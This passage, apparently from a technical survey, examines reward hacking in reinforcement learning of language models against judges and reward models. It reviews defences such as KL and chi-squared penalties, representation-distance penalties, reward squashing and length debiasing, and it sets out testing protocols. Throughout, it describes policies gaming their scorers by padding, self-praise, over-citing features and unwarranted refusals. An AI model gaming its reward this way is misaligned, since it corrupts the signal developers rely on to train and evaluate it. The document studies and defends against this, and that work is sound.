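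*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) seeks flat optima while training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. If flatness helps there too, the benefit can't come from avoiding sharp peaks in a reward model.

Flatness also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a policy depends only on the product of two parameters, both equal to 1, and the reward rises by one point per unit of that product. The gradient with respect to the two parameters is (1, 1), with a length of 1.4. Changing the parameters to 10 and 0.1 leaves the product and the policy's behaviour unchanged, but the gradient becomes (0.1, 10), with a length of 10. The gradient norm therefore depends partly on how the network stores the policy. Ackermann and colleagues used ordinary parameter distance. *SHAPO* (2026), a method for safe exploration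 in reinforcement learning, describes an alternative that measures the distance between policies by KL divergence, which depends on their behaviour.

For image generators, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) flattens the reward function itself by perturbing the reward model's inputs and parameters, so that a narrow peak in the reward influences the policy's update less. The evidence comes mostly from other automatic scores, with a small human study. The nearest equivalent for a language-model judge would be to average its scores over several rewordings of each response. This could weaken an exploit that depends on an exact string, but it would not correct a preference for length if every rewording is equally long.

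### The gradient norm as a warning sign

In the unregularised GSM8K run with the judge, the gradient norm rose as accuracy collapsed. Training already computes the gradient, so a developer can record its norm with almost no extra computation, provided they log it before the gradient is clipped to a maximum length. However, a rise in the norm is hard to interpret by itself.

Suppose a policy chooses between an ordinary response and an exploit that scores one point higher, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the exploit. If $p$ is the exploit's probability, the gradient of the average reward is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when the policy uses the exploit 1% of the time, 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 again at 99%. The gradient norm is therefore highest while the policy is adopting the exploit and low once the exploit is established, so monitoring the norm only late in training would not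 reveal the exploit.

The same formula describes a policy that is learning a correct solution worth one extra point. In the summarisation runs, the gradient norm also jumped after each reset while the policy was making real progress. A sudden rise in the norm is a good reason to read the current responses or obtain some verified labels, but it doesn't show that the policy is exploiting the judge.

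The size of a gradient does not identify individual exploits either. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient that would make each response more likely, which differs from the policy gradient because it ignores the reward. Its norm did not clearly separate honest responses from those that relied on a shortcut, but its direction was more informative. They compressed each gradient, scaled it to length 1 and sorted the results into two clusters. A strong language model then inspected 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contained the shortcuts.

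Wang and colleagues tested this on maths prompts that leaked the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. A program scored the responses. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained on these prompts solved 5.7% of the test problems without relying on the leak. Stopping early and then fine-tuning on responses that the detector classified as honest raised this to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for a random selection of correct answers and 48.4% for training without the leak. Wang and colleagues also argue that gradient regularisation mainly addresses superficial biases such as length. The method may not address even these, because a reward that favours length can still be smooth.

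### A judge that rewards length smoothly

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour an optimum that is flat but wrong. The penalty could then encourage exploitation, and a low gradient norm would be misleading. They did not observe this and say they know of no proxy reward with such an optimum, but a judge that consistently prefers longer answers could easily have one.

Let $m$ be the average length of a policy's responses in hundreds of words, and suppose it is the only thing training can change. True quality is highest at 300 words and the judge's score at 800:

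$$\text{quality}=9-\frac{(m-3)^2}{16}\qquad\qquad F(m)=9-\frac{(m-8)^2}{16}$$

| Average length | True quality | Judge's score | Gradient of the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 9.00 | 7.44 | 0.63 |
| 500 words | 8.75 | 8.44 | 0.38 |
| 800 words | 7.44 | 9.00 | 0 |

The two curves have the same shape, so the wrong optimum is exactly as flat as the right one. As training lengthens the policy's responses from 300 words to 800, the gradient norm falls steadily and quality falls too. A developer watching the norm would see a run that appears to be converging normally.

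The penalty doesn't help either. The penalised objective is

$$F(m)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(\frac{m-8}{8}\right)^2$$

Both terms are largest at $m=8$, so the optimum stays at 800 words for any positive $\gamma$. The penalty even pulls the policy towards longer responses, since the gradient is smallest for those responses. With $\gamma=1$, the penalty makes the pull towards 800 words 12.5% stronger. This illustrates the general result that, without outside information, no regulariser can guarantee that accepted errors are selectively removed.

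A preference for length is also likely to apply to every prompt, and training tends to amplify errors of that kind. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, using a program that accepted some wrong answers to reward it. They kept the number of accepted errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one. Before training, about 13% of the probability of being rewarded came from wrong answers. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, but rose to 16% when the same one worked on all 64. At three times the learning rate, the share for an error accepted on every problem rose by 60 percentage points. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network, which shows that it came from problems pushing the same parameters in the same direction.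 The experiment did not include gradient regularisation, so it is unknown whether the penalty would slow the growth of such an error.

A developer can use the padding test for length bias to check beforehand which kind of fault a judge has, by adding one, two, four and eight empty sentences to the same response. If the score jumps at a particular phrase or string, gradient regularisation might help. If the score climbs steadily with every addition, the reward will have no sharp peak for gradient regularisation to avoid, so the developer should penalise length directly or change the judge.

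## Limiting how far the policy and its scores can move

Gradient regularisation doesn't stop a policy from following a judge's smooth preference for length. Developers can also limit the policy and its scores more directly. One kind of penalty keeps the policy's responses close to those of a reference model, and another keeps them in a familiar region of the scorer's internal representation. Reshaping the scores can reduce how much the policy gains from very high ones. None of these methods uses verified labels, so they can't distinguish an exploit from a real improvement that looks equally unusual.

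### What a KL penalty prevents and what it costs

A KL penalty penalises the policy for writing responses that the reference model rarely writes. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) varied the penalty's weight while training policies against a learned reward model that overrated long answers. A larger weight kept responses from growing too long, but the policy stayed closer to its starting point and did worse in comparisons.

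The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so it can be larger for a harmless change than for an exploit. Suppose a fixed opening phrase raises the judge's score without improving the response, and the reference model writes it once in 1,000 responses. Always using the phrase adds about 6.9 nats. A clearer writing style that adds only 0.05 nats per token adds 25 nats over 500 tokens.

Many recent training runs leave the penalty out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Xiaomi's first MiMo among them. Open-Reasoner-Zero found that the penalty restricted the growth in response length that reasoning models need for longer solutions. In Skywork-OR1, the penalty held the policy so close to the reference model that accuracy on a competition benchmark stopped improving. But Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and reported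 substantial gains.

Direct comparisons of training with and without the penalty give mixed results. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with three versions of GRPO, and removing the penalty changed average accuracy by less than one point, raising it in two cases and lowering it in the third. The model in *APO* (2025), which reads images as well as text, learned faster without the penalty, but its reasoning later deteriorated and it did worse on general benchmarks. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a penalty weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Policies in that project still found ways to exploit the reward, such as adding empty tags to collect a bonus for length.

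*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the case for dropping the KL penalty applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. The type of scorer probably matters too, because most of these reasoning runs used programs to check final answers, which gives a policy fewer errors to exploit than a judge does. Their success without the penalty is therefore weak evidence for dropping it when a judge supplies the reward.

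Even a strong KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few responses receive enormous overestimates. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites this result from Kwa and colleagues. If the reference model writes such a response once in a billion times and the policy writes it once in 1,000, the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, but an overestimate of 1,000 points would raise the average reward by one point. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't make an error that large, and the same change in the policy would raise its average score by at most 0.009.

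### Charging more for rare responses

The *chi-squared divergence* reacts much more strongly to a rare response that becomes common. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, it is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Suppose a policy can write only two responses, an honest one and an exploit that it writes 0.1% of the time before training.

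| Probability of the exploit | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 249 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 999 |

If the judge scores the exploit one point higher, the exploit's probability can rise to 96% with a KL weight of 0.1, but only to 0.6% with a chi-squared weight of 0.1. The two weights aren't comparable, though, and a KL weight of 0.56 also limits the probability to 0.6%.

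At those settings, the two penalties differ mainly in how they treat common responses. Suppose the response with the extra point is instead a better solution that the policy already writes 30% of the time. The KL penalty lets it rise to 72%, and the chi-squared penalty lets it rise to 100%. Chi-squared is clearly better here if common responses are safe. But if the judge overrates a padded answer that the policy already writes 20% of the time, the KL penalty limits it to 60%, while the chi-squared penalty lets it reach 100%. Either penalty would hold down a correct solution that starts at 0.1% as firmly as an equally rare exploit, which is a serious drawback on hard problems.

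### The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies*

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee improvement over the starting policy. They assume that the proxy reward and target quality have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the starting policy's responses. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the changes in average proxy reward and quality, and let $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ be the standard deviations before training. Then

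$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

This result follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If both rewards are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the proxy equals $\rho$ times the quality plus an error with variance $1-\rho^2$. The inequality implies that moving to a new policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and the chi-squared divergence. Any rise in the average proxy reward beyond this limit for the error must come from quality.

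Maximising the right-hand side is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda=\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved.

For example, suppose a policy writes weak answers and good answers 49.95% of the time each, and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The judge scores them 0, 1 and 2, but the exploit is as worthless as a weak answer, so their true qualities are 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between score and true quality is 0.992. By the judge's scores alone, always writing the exploit improves on this policy by 2.99 standard deviations, compared with 0.99 for always writing the good answer. The lower limit on true improvement ranks the good answer higher, at +0.87 compared with -1.00 for the exploit.

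The weak point is that a developer has to estimate the correlation from verified labels. A sample of 500 labelled responses has a 61% chance of not containing the exploit. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, $\lambda$ would be zero and the penalty would disappear. A developer should therefore choose a larger $\lambda$ than the one calculated from the sample.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. In the one with a language model, a small learned reward model supplied the reward and a larger one measured quality. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best chi-squared weight gave 16.94 and the best KL weight 16.81, each a median over five runs. The comparison is fair because each method used its best weight, but the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. Chi-squared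 also did well over a wider range of weights, which may matter more to a developer who can't measure quality during tuning.

In tasks with many steps, the penalty also has to cover the situations that a policy's actions lead to. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalising differences in individual doses gave no improvement over the starting policy, because small differences in dose added up to unhealthy glucose levels. Penalising differences in the visited states and actions together raised the true reward from -72,600 to -47,600. Language-model agents that use tools over many steps could have the same problem. For single responses, the two penalties are identical.

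*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the penalty with a max-min objective, which trains the policy for the worst case among possible true rewards. This objective has its own lower bound on the policy's true improvement, and the bound rises as the objective does.

### Distance inside a reward model

If we measure how far the policy has moved by how likely the reference model is to write its responses, a harmless rewording counts as a large change. Measuring distance in the scorer's internal representation can avoid this, if that representation separates good responses from exploits.

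*InfoRM* (2024) introduced a learned reward model designed for this purpose. It compresses each response into a vector $s$ with some random noise and calculates the score $g(s)$ from that vector alone. Training maximises

$$\log\sigma\left(g(s^+)-g(s^-)\right)-\beta\sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(s\mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The second term charges for every bit of information that the vector retains about a response, so the model keeps only what helps to predict preferences. This should remove accidental patterns in the training data. But if the raters prefer padding, length helps to predict their choices, and the model has a reason to keep it.

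In a follow-up, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, added a penalty on unusual vectors. They measure the *Mahalanobis distance* from the starting policy's responses, whose vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

The reward becomes $g(s)-\gamma D(s)$, where $D(s)$ is a distance that measures movement in each direction in standard deviations. If a two-dimensional representation has standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, moving one unit gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

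The researchers also monitor the share of responses that are significant outliers at the 1% level, which means a distance above 3.03 for normally distributed vectors in two dimensions. With an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as the policy began to exploit the reward model.

The researchers trained four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and used GPT-4 to compare the responses. The table shows how often the Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won and lost against alternatives. The remaining comparisons were ties.

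| Alternative | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 6.4% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 66.3% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Ensemble, minimum score | 45.5% / 16.7% | 51.3% / 14.9% |
| InfoRM alone | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |

Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model helped on harmlessness prompts, where exploitation was worse, but hurt on helpfulness prompts. The distance penalty did not hurt on helpfulness prompts, although it added little to InfoRM there. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with the ordinary reward model.

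GPT-4 also decided which responses counted as exploits, looking for known faults such as excessive caution, repetition and off-topic answers. The evidence that exploits are outliers therefore covers only faults that GPT-4 could recognise. Outliers in the ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to exploits, so a developer can't expect the same result from adding the distance penalty to an existing scorer.

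### Bias directions in a judge's hidden states

Prompted judges have no trained bottleneck, but their hidden states also contain traces of bias. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, gave seven language-model judges answers to 4,500 questions, along with versions that presented the same content differently. One version added a claim that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and another added a claim that it had been carefully revised.

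The researchers analysed the hidden states of three open models and found that these additions shifted answers away from the cluster of ordinary ones, in directions that depended on the type of bias. They then changed a hidden state $h$ in one layer to $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is a bias direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the direction to a plain answer's hidden state reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from an altered answer's hidden state largely restored the original score. Random directions with the same strength had less than a tenth of the effect.

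A linear predictor trained on the hidden states could also predict when a judge would score an answer unfairly. On three benchmarks left out of its training, it ranked an unfairly scored answer correctly against a fairly scored one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

However, the predictor is meant to find scores that are too low, while a policy exploits scores that are too high. Most of the flattering additions hardly raised scores. The main exception was the claim of careful revision, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by about 0.8 points out of 10. The experiment also used fixed judges and trained no policy. To use these directions as a penalty, a developer would first have to find the ones that inflate scores, then check that the policy doesn't start exploiting a bias outside the list.

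### Exploited responses need not be outliers

A policy can exploit a judge without writing any unusual responses. Suppose one direction in the representation tracks length, and the starting policy's responses average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100. After training against a judge that overrates length, every response has between 420 and 480 words. The share of outliers at the 1% level would fall from 1% to zero, because every response is within 1.8 standard deviations of the old average and an outlier must be at least 2.58 away.

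Comparing averages makes the change obvious. The mean length of 100 responses from the starting policy has a standard error of 10 words, so a shift of 150 words is 15 standard errors. Developers who monitor a representation should therefore track the average position of responses as well as the share of outliers, though neither measure shows whether a shift is good or bad.

### Reducing the value of very high scores

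The third kind of limit leaves the policy free to move but makes extreme scores less attractive. Fu and colleagues first subtract the score of a response from the reference model, then apply the logistic function $\sigma$. With $M$ reference responses, the reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\left(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(m)}\right)$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. For a learned reward model, each term is the model's probability that the new response is preferred to the reference. A single reference response worked about as well as ten.

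If the reference scores 0, a rise from 2 to 3 adds 0.072 to the reward, about 340 times as much as the 0.0002 added by a rise from 8 to 9. Giving less reward for gains at high scores makes sense if those scores are unreliable, as they were in the experiments. Predicted preferences matched a separate judge's win rates up to about 0.8, a lead of 1.4 points over the reference. Beyond that, higher predictions no longer reliably meant better responses.

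The logistic function always increases, so with one reference it preserves the ranking of responses to a prompt. In the running example, a reference score of 4 turns the judge's scores of 4, 4, 5 and 9 into rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. The padded wrong answer still ranks first, but it has less influence on the group's average, so the short correct solution's centred advantage rises from -0.5 to +0.05 and training reinforces both responses.

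Squashing also makes a KL penalty more effective. Suppose an exploit scores 9 and a good answer 3, both relative to the reference. With a KL weight of 0.1 and raw scores, the best policy multiplies the odds of the exploit against the good answer by $e^{60}$. With squashed scores, the factor is only 1.6. Lowering the KL weight to 0.005 raises this factor to about 13,000, so the policy can still favour the exploit if the penalty is weak.

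As with HERO's bands, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel much of the benefit of squashing. If three responses score 3 and one exploit scores 9, the exploit's advantage under GRPO is 1.73 with or without squashing. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, squashing reduces the advantage from 4.5 to 0.04.

### Removing length from the reward

*ODIN* targets a single bias and removes it from a learned reward model. The model has two output heads, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). During training, their sum has to predict which response people preferred. An additional loss separates them:

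$$\left|\mathrm{corr}(r^Q,L)\right|-\mathrm{corr}(r^L,L)$$

where $L$ is the response's length in tokens. Minimising it pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards 1. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

In their 2024 experiments, Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal response lengths. Policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter were tuned with a larger search over settings that included clipped rewards and length penalties. This held for PPO and for ReMax, a simpler algorithm.

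The method treats any link between length and quality as a bias, so the quality head loses useful information when longer answers are better. Zero correlation also rules out only a linear relationship, so a head that gives high scores to both very short and very long answers can satisfy the loss, and the policy can then choose the long ones. The loss covers only the lengths in the training data, and the policy can write longer responses.

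### The methods in direct comparison

Fu and colleagues tested several of these methods on Gemma2-2B with PPO and a learned reward model that was right on about 70% of preference pairs. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained policy with the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below are adjusted for length. The starting policy's responses had an average length of 899.

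| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Averaged reward model weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Centred and squashed | 70.8% | 1,207 |

ODIN produced the longest responses of any method, the opposite of its purpose. During a second pass through the training data, quality declined for the second and third best methods but stayed high with squashed scores.

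However, the standard KL weight in these experiments was only 0.005. In a separate test with unchanged rewards, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. The table therefore compares the methods under a weak KL penalty and doesn't show how much better squashing would do than a well-tuned penalty.

Squashing had a smaller advantage with GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under the unchanged reward fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. The win rate also declined with squashing, but ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, neither run collapsed, and the win rate was slightly higher with the unchanged reward (84%) than with squashing (81%). Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to GRPO's lack of a critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that very large rewards can destabilise.

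They also suggest stopping training when the squashed reward levels off, since win rates were still high at that point in their experiments. This requires no outside evaluation, but a squashed reward has to level off as it approaches 1, whether the policy gave better answers or exploited the scorer.

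## Testing a trained policy for judge exploitation

A quality measure not used in training can show whether a policy has improved or exploited its judge. Testing a defence takes more work, because the developer also has to find out how the same training would have turned out without the defence.

### A protocol for testing a defence

1. Choose the quality measure before training, and keep it out of the reward, the tuning and the choice of checkpoint.
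2. Save checkpoints throughout the run. At each one, record the judge's score and the quality measure on the same held-out prompts, both overall and for each category of prompt.
3. Tune the undefended baseline as carefully as the defence.
4. Allow both the same compute and the same number of verified labels.
5. Train each with at least three seeds.
6. Continue until quality clearly falls in the undefended run, and train the defended run at least as long.
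7. If accurate labels exist, repeat the training with them as the reward.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured quality can hide exploitation completely, because an undefended policy stopped at its peak quality shows none of the later decline. The judge's score alone can't identify that peak.

Measuring quality only at the end of training can also mislead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI trained a policy on a weak judge's scores for medical answers. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown an improvement and missed the decline.

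An overall average can hide a failure on one kind of prompt. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe a judge that rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The policy then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, although its overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal. It could still answer them, and got 94% right when the researchers blocked the refusal.

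An untuned baseline makes a defence look better than it is. Fu and colleagues' comparison of reward-shaping methods, for instance, used a very weak KL penalty throughout. Giving the defence a larger budget than the baseline has the same effect. Evaluators should compare a panel of five judges with the best single judge available for the same money, and a defence that uses 1,000 labels with another use of those labels.

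Several seeds are necessary because exploitation depends partly on chance. When Zhou trained a Gemma policy five times, it exploited the judge in three of the runs. If a useless defence leaves that 60% chance unchanged, then with one run each, there is a 24% chance that the undefended policy exploits the judge and the defended one doesn't. With three runs each, the chance that all the undefended policies exploit the judge and none of the defended ones do is only 1.4%.

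Short runs can miss exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in eight settings, each with a deliberately biased judge. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and not at all in the other two. A test that ended at step 150 would have found it in only three of the eight, and any defence would have looked successful in the other five.

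A defence can also delay exploitation simply by slowing training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by recording the training reward on familiar prompts, along with scores from a stronger judge every 20 steps. If the defended run has gained much less reward, the comparison should continue until it has gained about as much as the undefended run had when its quality fell. A successfully defended run may never reach that reward, because part of the undefended run's reward came from the judge's errors. In that case, the defended run's quality should keep rising or hold steady over a much longer run.

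Training a policy on accurate labels helps separate the judge's effects from those of the training recipe. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy did not improve when a judge supplied the reward. With correct labels as the reward, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe could teach the policy and the judge's reward caused the failure. Another change early in training appeared under both rewards, so it wasn't a sign of exploitation.

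### Hidden answer checks

The most direct quality measure is an answer key that neither the judge nor the training process sees. Zhou used one in the experiment where the judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed at 20%. The same Qwen3 model wrote and judged the answers, then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO). After two rounds, the gap between pass rate and accuracy on 1,319 test problems was 73.5 points, with a standard deviation of about one point across three seeds.

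Zhou repeated the training but rewarded exact matches instead. The gap then changed by less than a point and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not from DPO.

With accuracy $a$, pass rate $p$ and the judge's error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ as before, the gap is

$$p-a=(1-a)\rho^+-a\rho^-\le 1-a$$

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a developer should test a defence on prompts that the policy often gets wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason step by step, its initial accuracy was 83.6%, which limited the gap to 16.4 points. The measured gap was 8.6 points.

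Monitoring the form of the answers would not have replaced checking them against the answer key. After training, the wrong answers that Zhou's judge accepted were shorter on average than before. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* gives an example of a wrong answer that looks ordinary and that a stronger judge accepted. Every step is correct until the last, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and writes 31 instead of 41.

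An answer key can't reveal faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, and it can't be used to assess a summary. For summaries, an expert could label 200 responses at each of five checkpoints, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes per response. If around 70% are acceptable, the difference in the acceptable share between two checkpoints has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a fall of less than about nine points could be noise. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces this uncertainty.

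### Adding a known bias to the judge

Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment for tasks without an answer key. One judge scores each response against a rubric written for the prompt. A second judge looks for one chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The reward is

$$r_{\text{biased}}=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Training uses the sum, but the researchers record the clean score separately. If the reward rises while the clean score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the added bias.

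They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and medical questions, using Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. They defined the start of exploitation as the first step by which two measures had each passed a threshold: the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of them and used the most common result.

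Exploitation began earlier when the feature was more closely associated with good work. In the medical setting, self-praise was at first less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, and the policy didn't begin exploiting it until step 460. Blessing phrases were about equally common in both, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. A test with a single added bias may therefore be much too easy or too hard, so it makes sense to test at least one bias that policies find early and one that they find late.

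The exploits damaged the intended skill. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares responses, can fail to reveal such damage. Among the policies trained on instruction following, the one that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without the bias. But on IFBench, which tests instruction following itself, it scored 23.7, compared with 33.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favours self-praise.

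CHERRL also offers a way to test detectors. An agent that read only the prompts, rubrics, responses and rewards located the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five runs and placed it 82 steps too late in the sixth. Two monitors that looked at each step separately missed it in three runs. Every run in this comparison contained an exploit, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

The main limitation is that the clean score comes from a language model with its own biases. If the policy exploits one of those, the clean score rises too, so the exploitation can go undetected. CHERRL can show that a defence resists the added bias, but each run contained only one, and natural biases may be harder to isolate.

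### A task with an exact reward

A program can compute the true reward if the task is narrow enough. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, asked policies to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the destination, which could combine in 124,416 ways. A program could therefore compute every smallest set of features that was enough to determine the decision.

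The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a smallest set of features sufficient to fix the decision that the explanation cites. Suppose three features decide a case and an explanation cites eight, including those three. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.375, which gives an F1 score of 0.55. A faulty check that tests only whether the cited features are sufficient would give it the maximum score.

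The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps using rewards from several faulty scorers, and the exact program also scored every response. The starting policy had a true reward of 0.731 on held-out cases. The table shows one run per scorer.

| Scorer used in training | Its final score | Final true reward | Steps without a training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.932 | 0.838 | 11 |
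| Sufficiency of the cited features | 1.000 | 0.667 | 68 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 | 137 |
| 15% random errors per feature | 0.515 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.865 | 26 |

Three scorers ended at 1.000, but only one had improved the policy. The policy trained on the sufficiency check exploited it by citing more features, 7.5 on average instead of 6.0, although its explanations became slightly shorter. The check on the decision alone soon gave every response full marks, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. The language-model judge did no measurable harm here, but it mainly had to identify which features an explanation cited, a much simpler task than judging an essay, and the researchers trained with it only once.

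They also measured how often each scorer, before training, preferred the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency check did so 21% of the time and the check on the decision 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Together, this error rate and the share of steps with a training signal predicted the damage fairly well. At the same error rate, scorers that overrated explanations did more harm than those that underrated them.

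The sufficiency check reduced true reward by 0.218 points in the original experiments. In a replication with a second implementation, it reduced true reward in all ten runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096 points. The reduction exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs.

Even an exact measure can hide exploitation if it combines several qualities. When the researchers tested the policies on real access rules, the one that had learned to cite nearly everything got the highest F1 score, 0.779, with a recall of 0.965 but a precision of only 0.702. Developers should therefore report the parts of a combined score separately. The task is also very different from summarising or giving advice, so it is better for studying how a defence works than for predicting its effect on other tasks.

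### A panel of judges from other model families

For open-ended tasks, researchers often use stronger judges to measure quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to answer medical and science questions. The training judge checked each response against a rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to responses from saved checkpoints, and its verdicts never influenced training.

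The researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had just learned to satisfy. For each criterion on each prompt, let $w$ be its weight in the rubric. Let $N$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The *exploitation rate* is

$$\frac{\sum wNJ}{\sum wN}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The actual rates may be higher because a credit counts as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it.

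The panel detected errors in applying the rubric but couldn't detect faults in the rubric itself. The same three judges compared pairs of responses from before and after training with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the medical rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including some piece of content, so the policy scored higher by adding more.

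A developer should collect panel verdicts with and without the rubric. The panel can still be wrong in both cases, since judges from different families share many errors. Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat the panel as ground truth. They also trained each configuration with only one seed.

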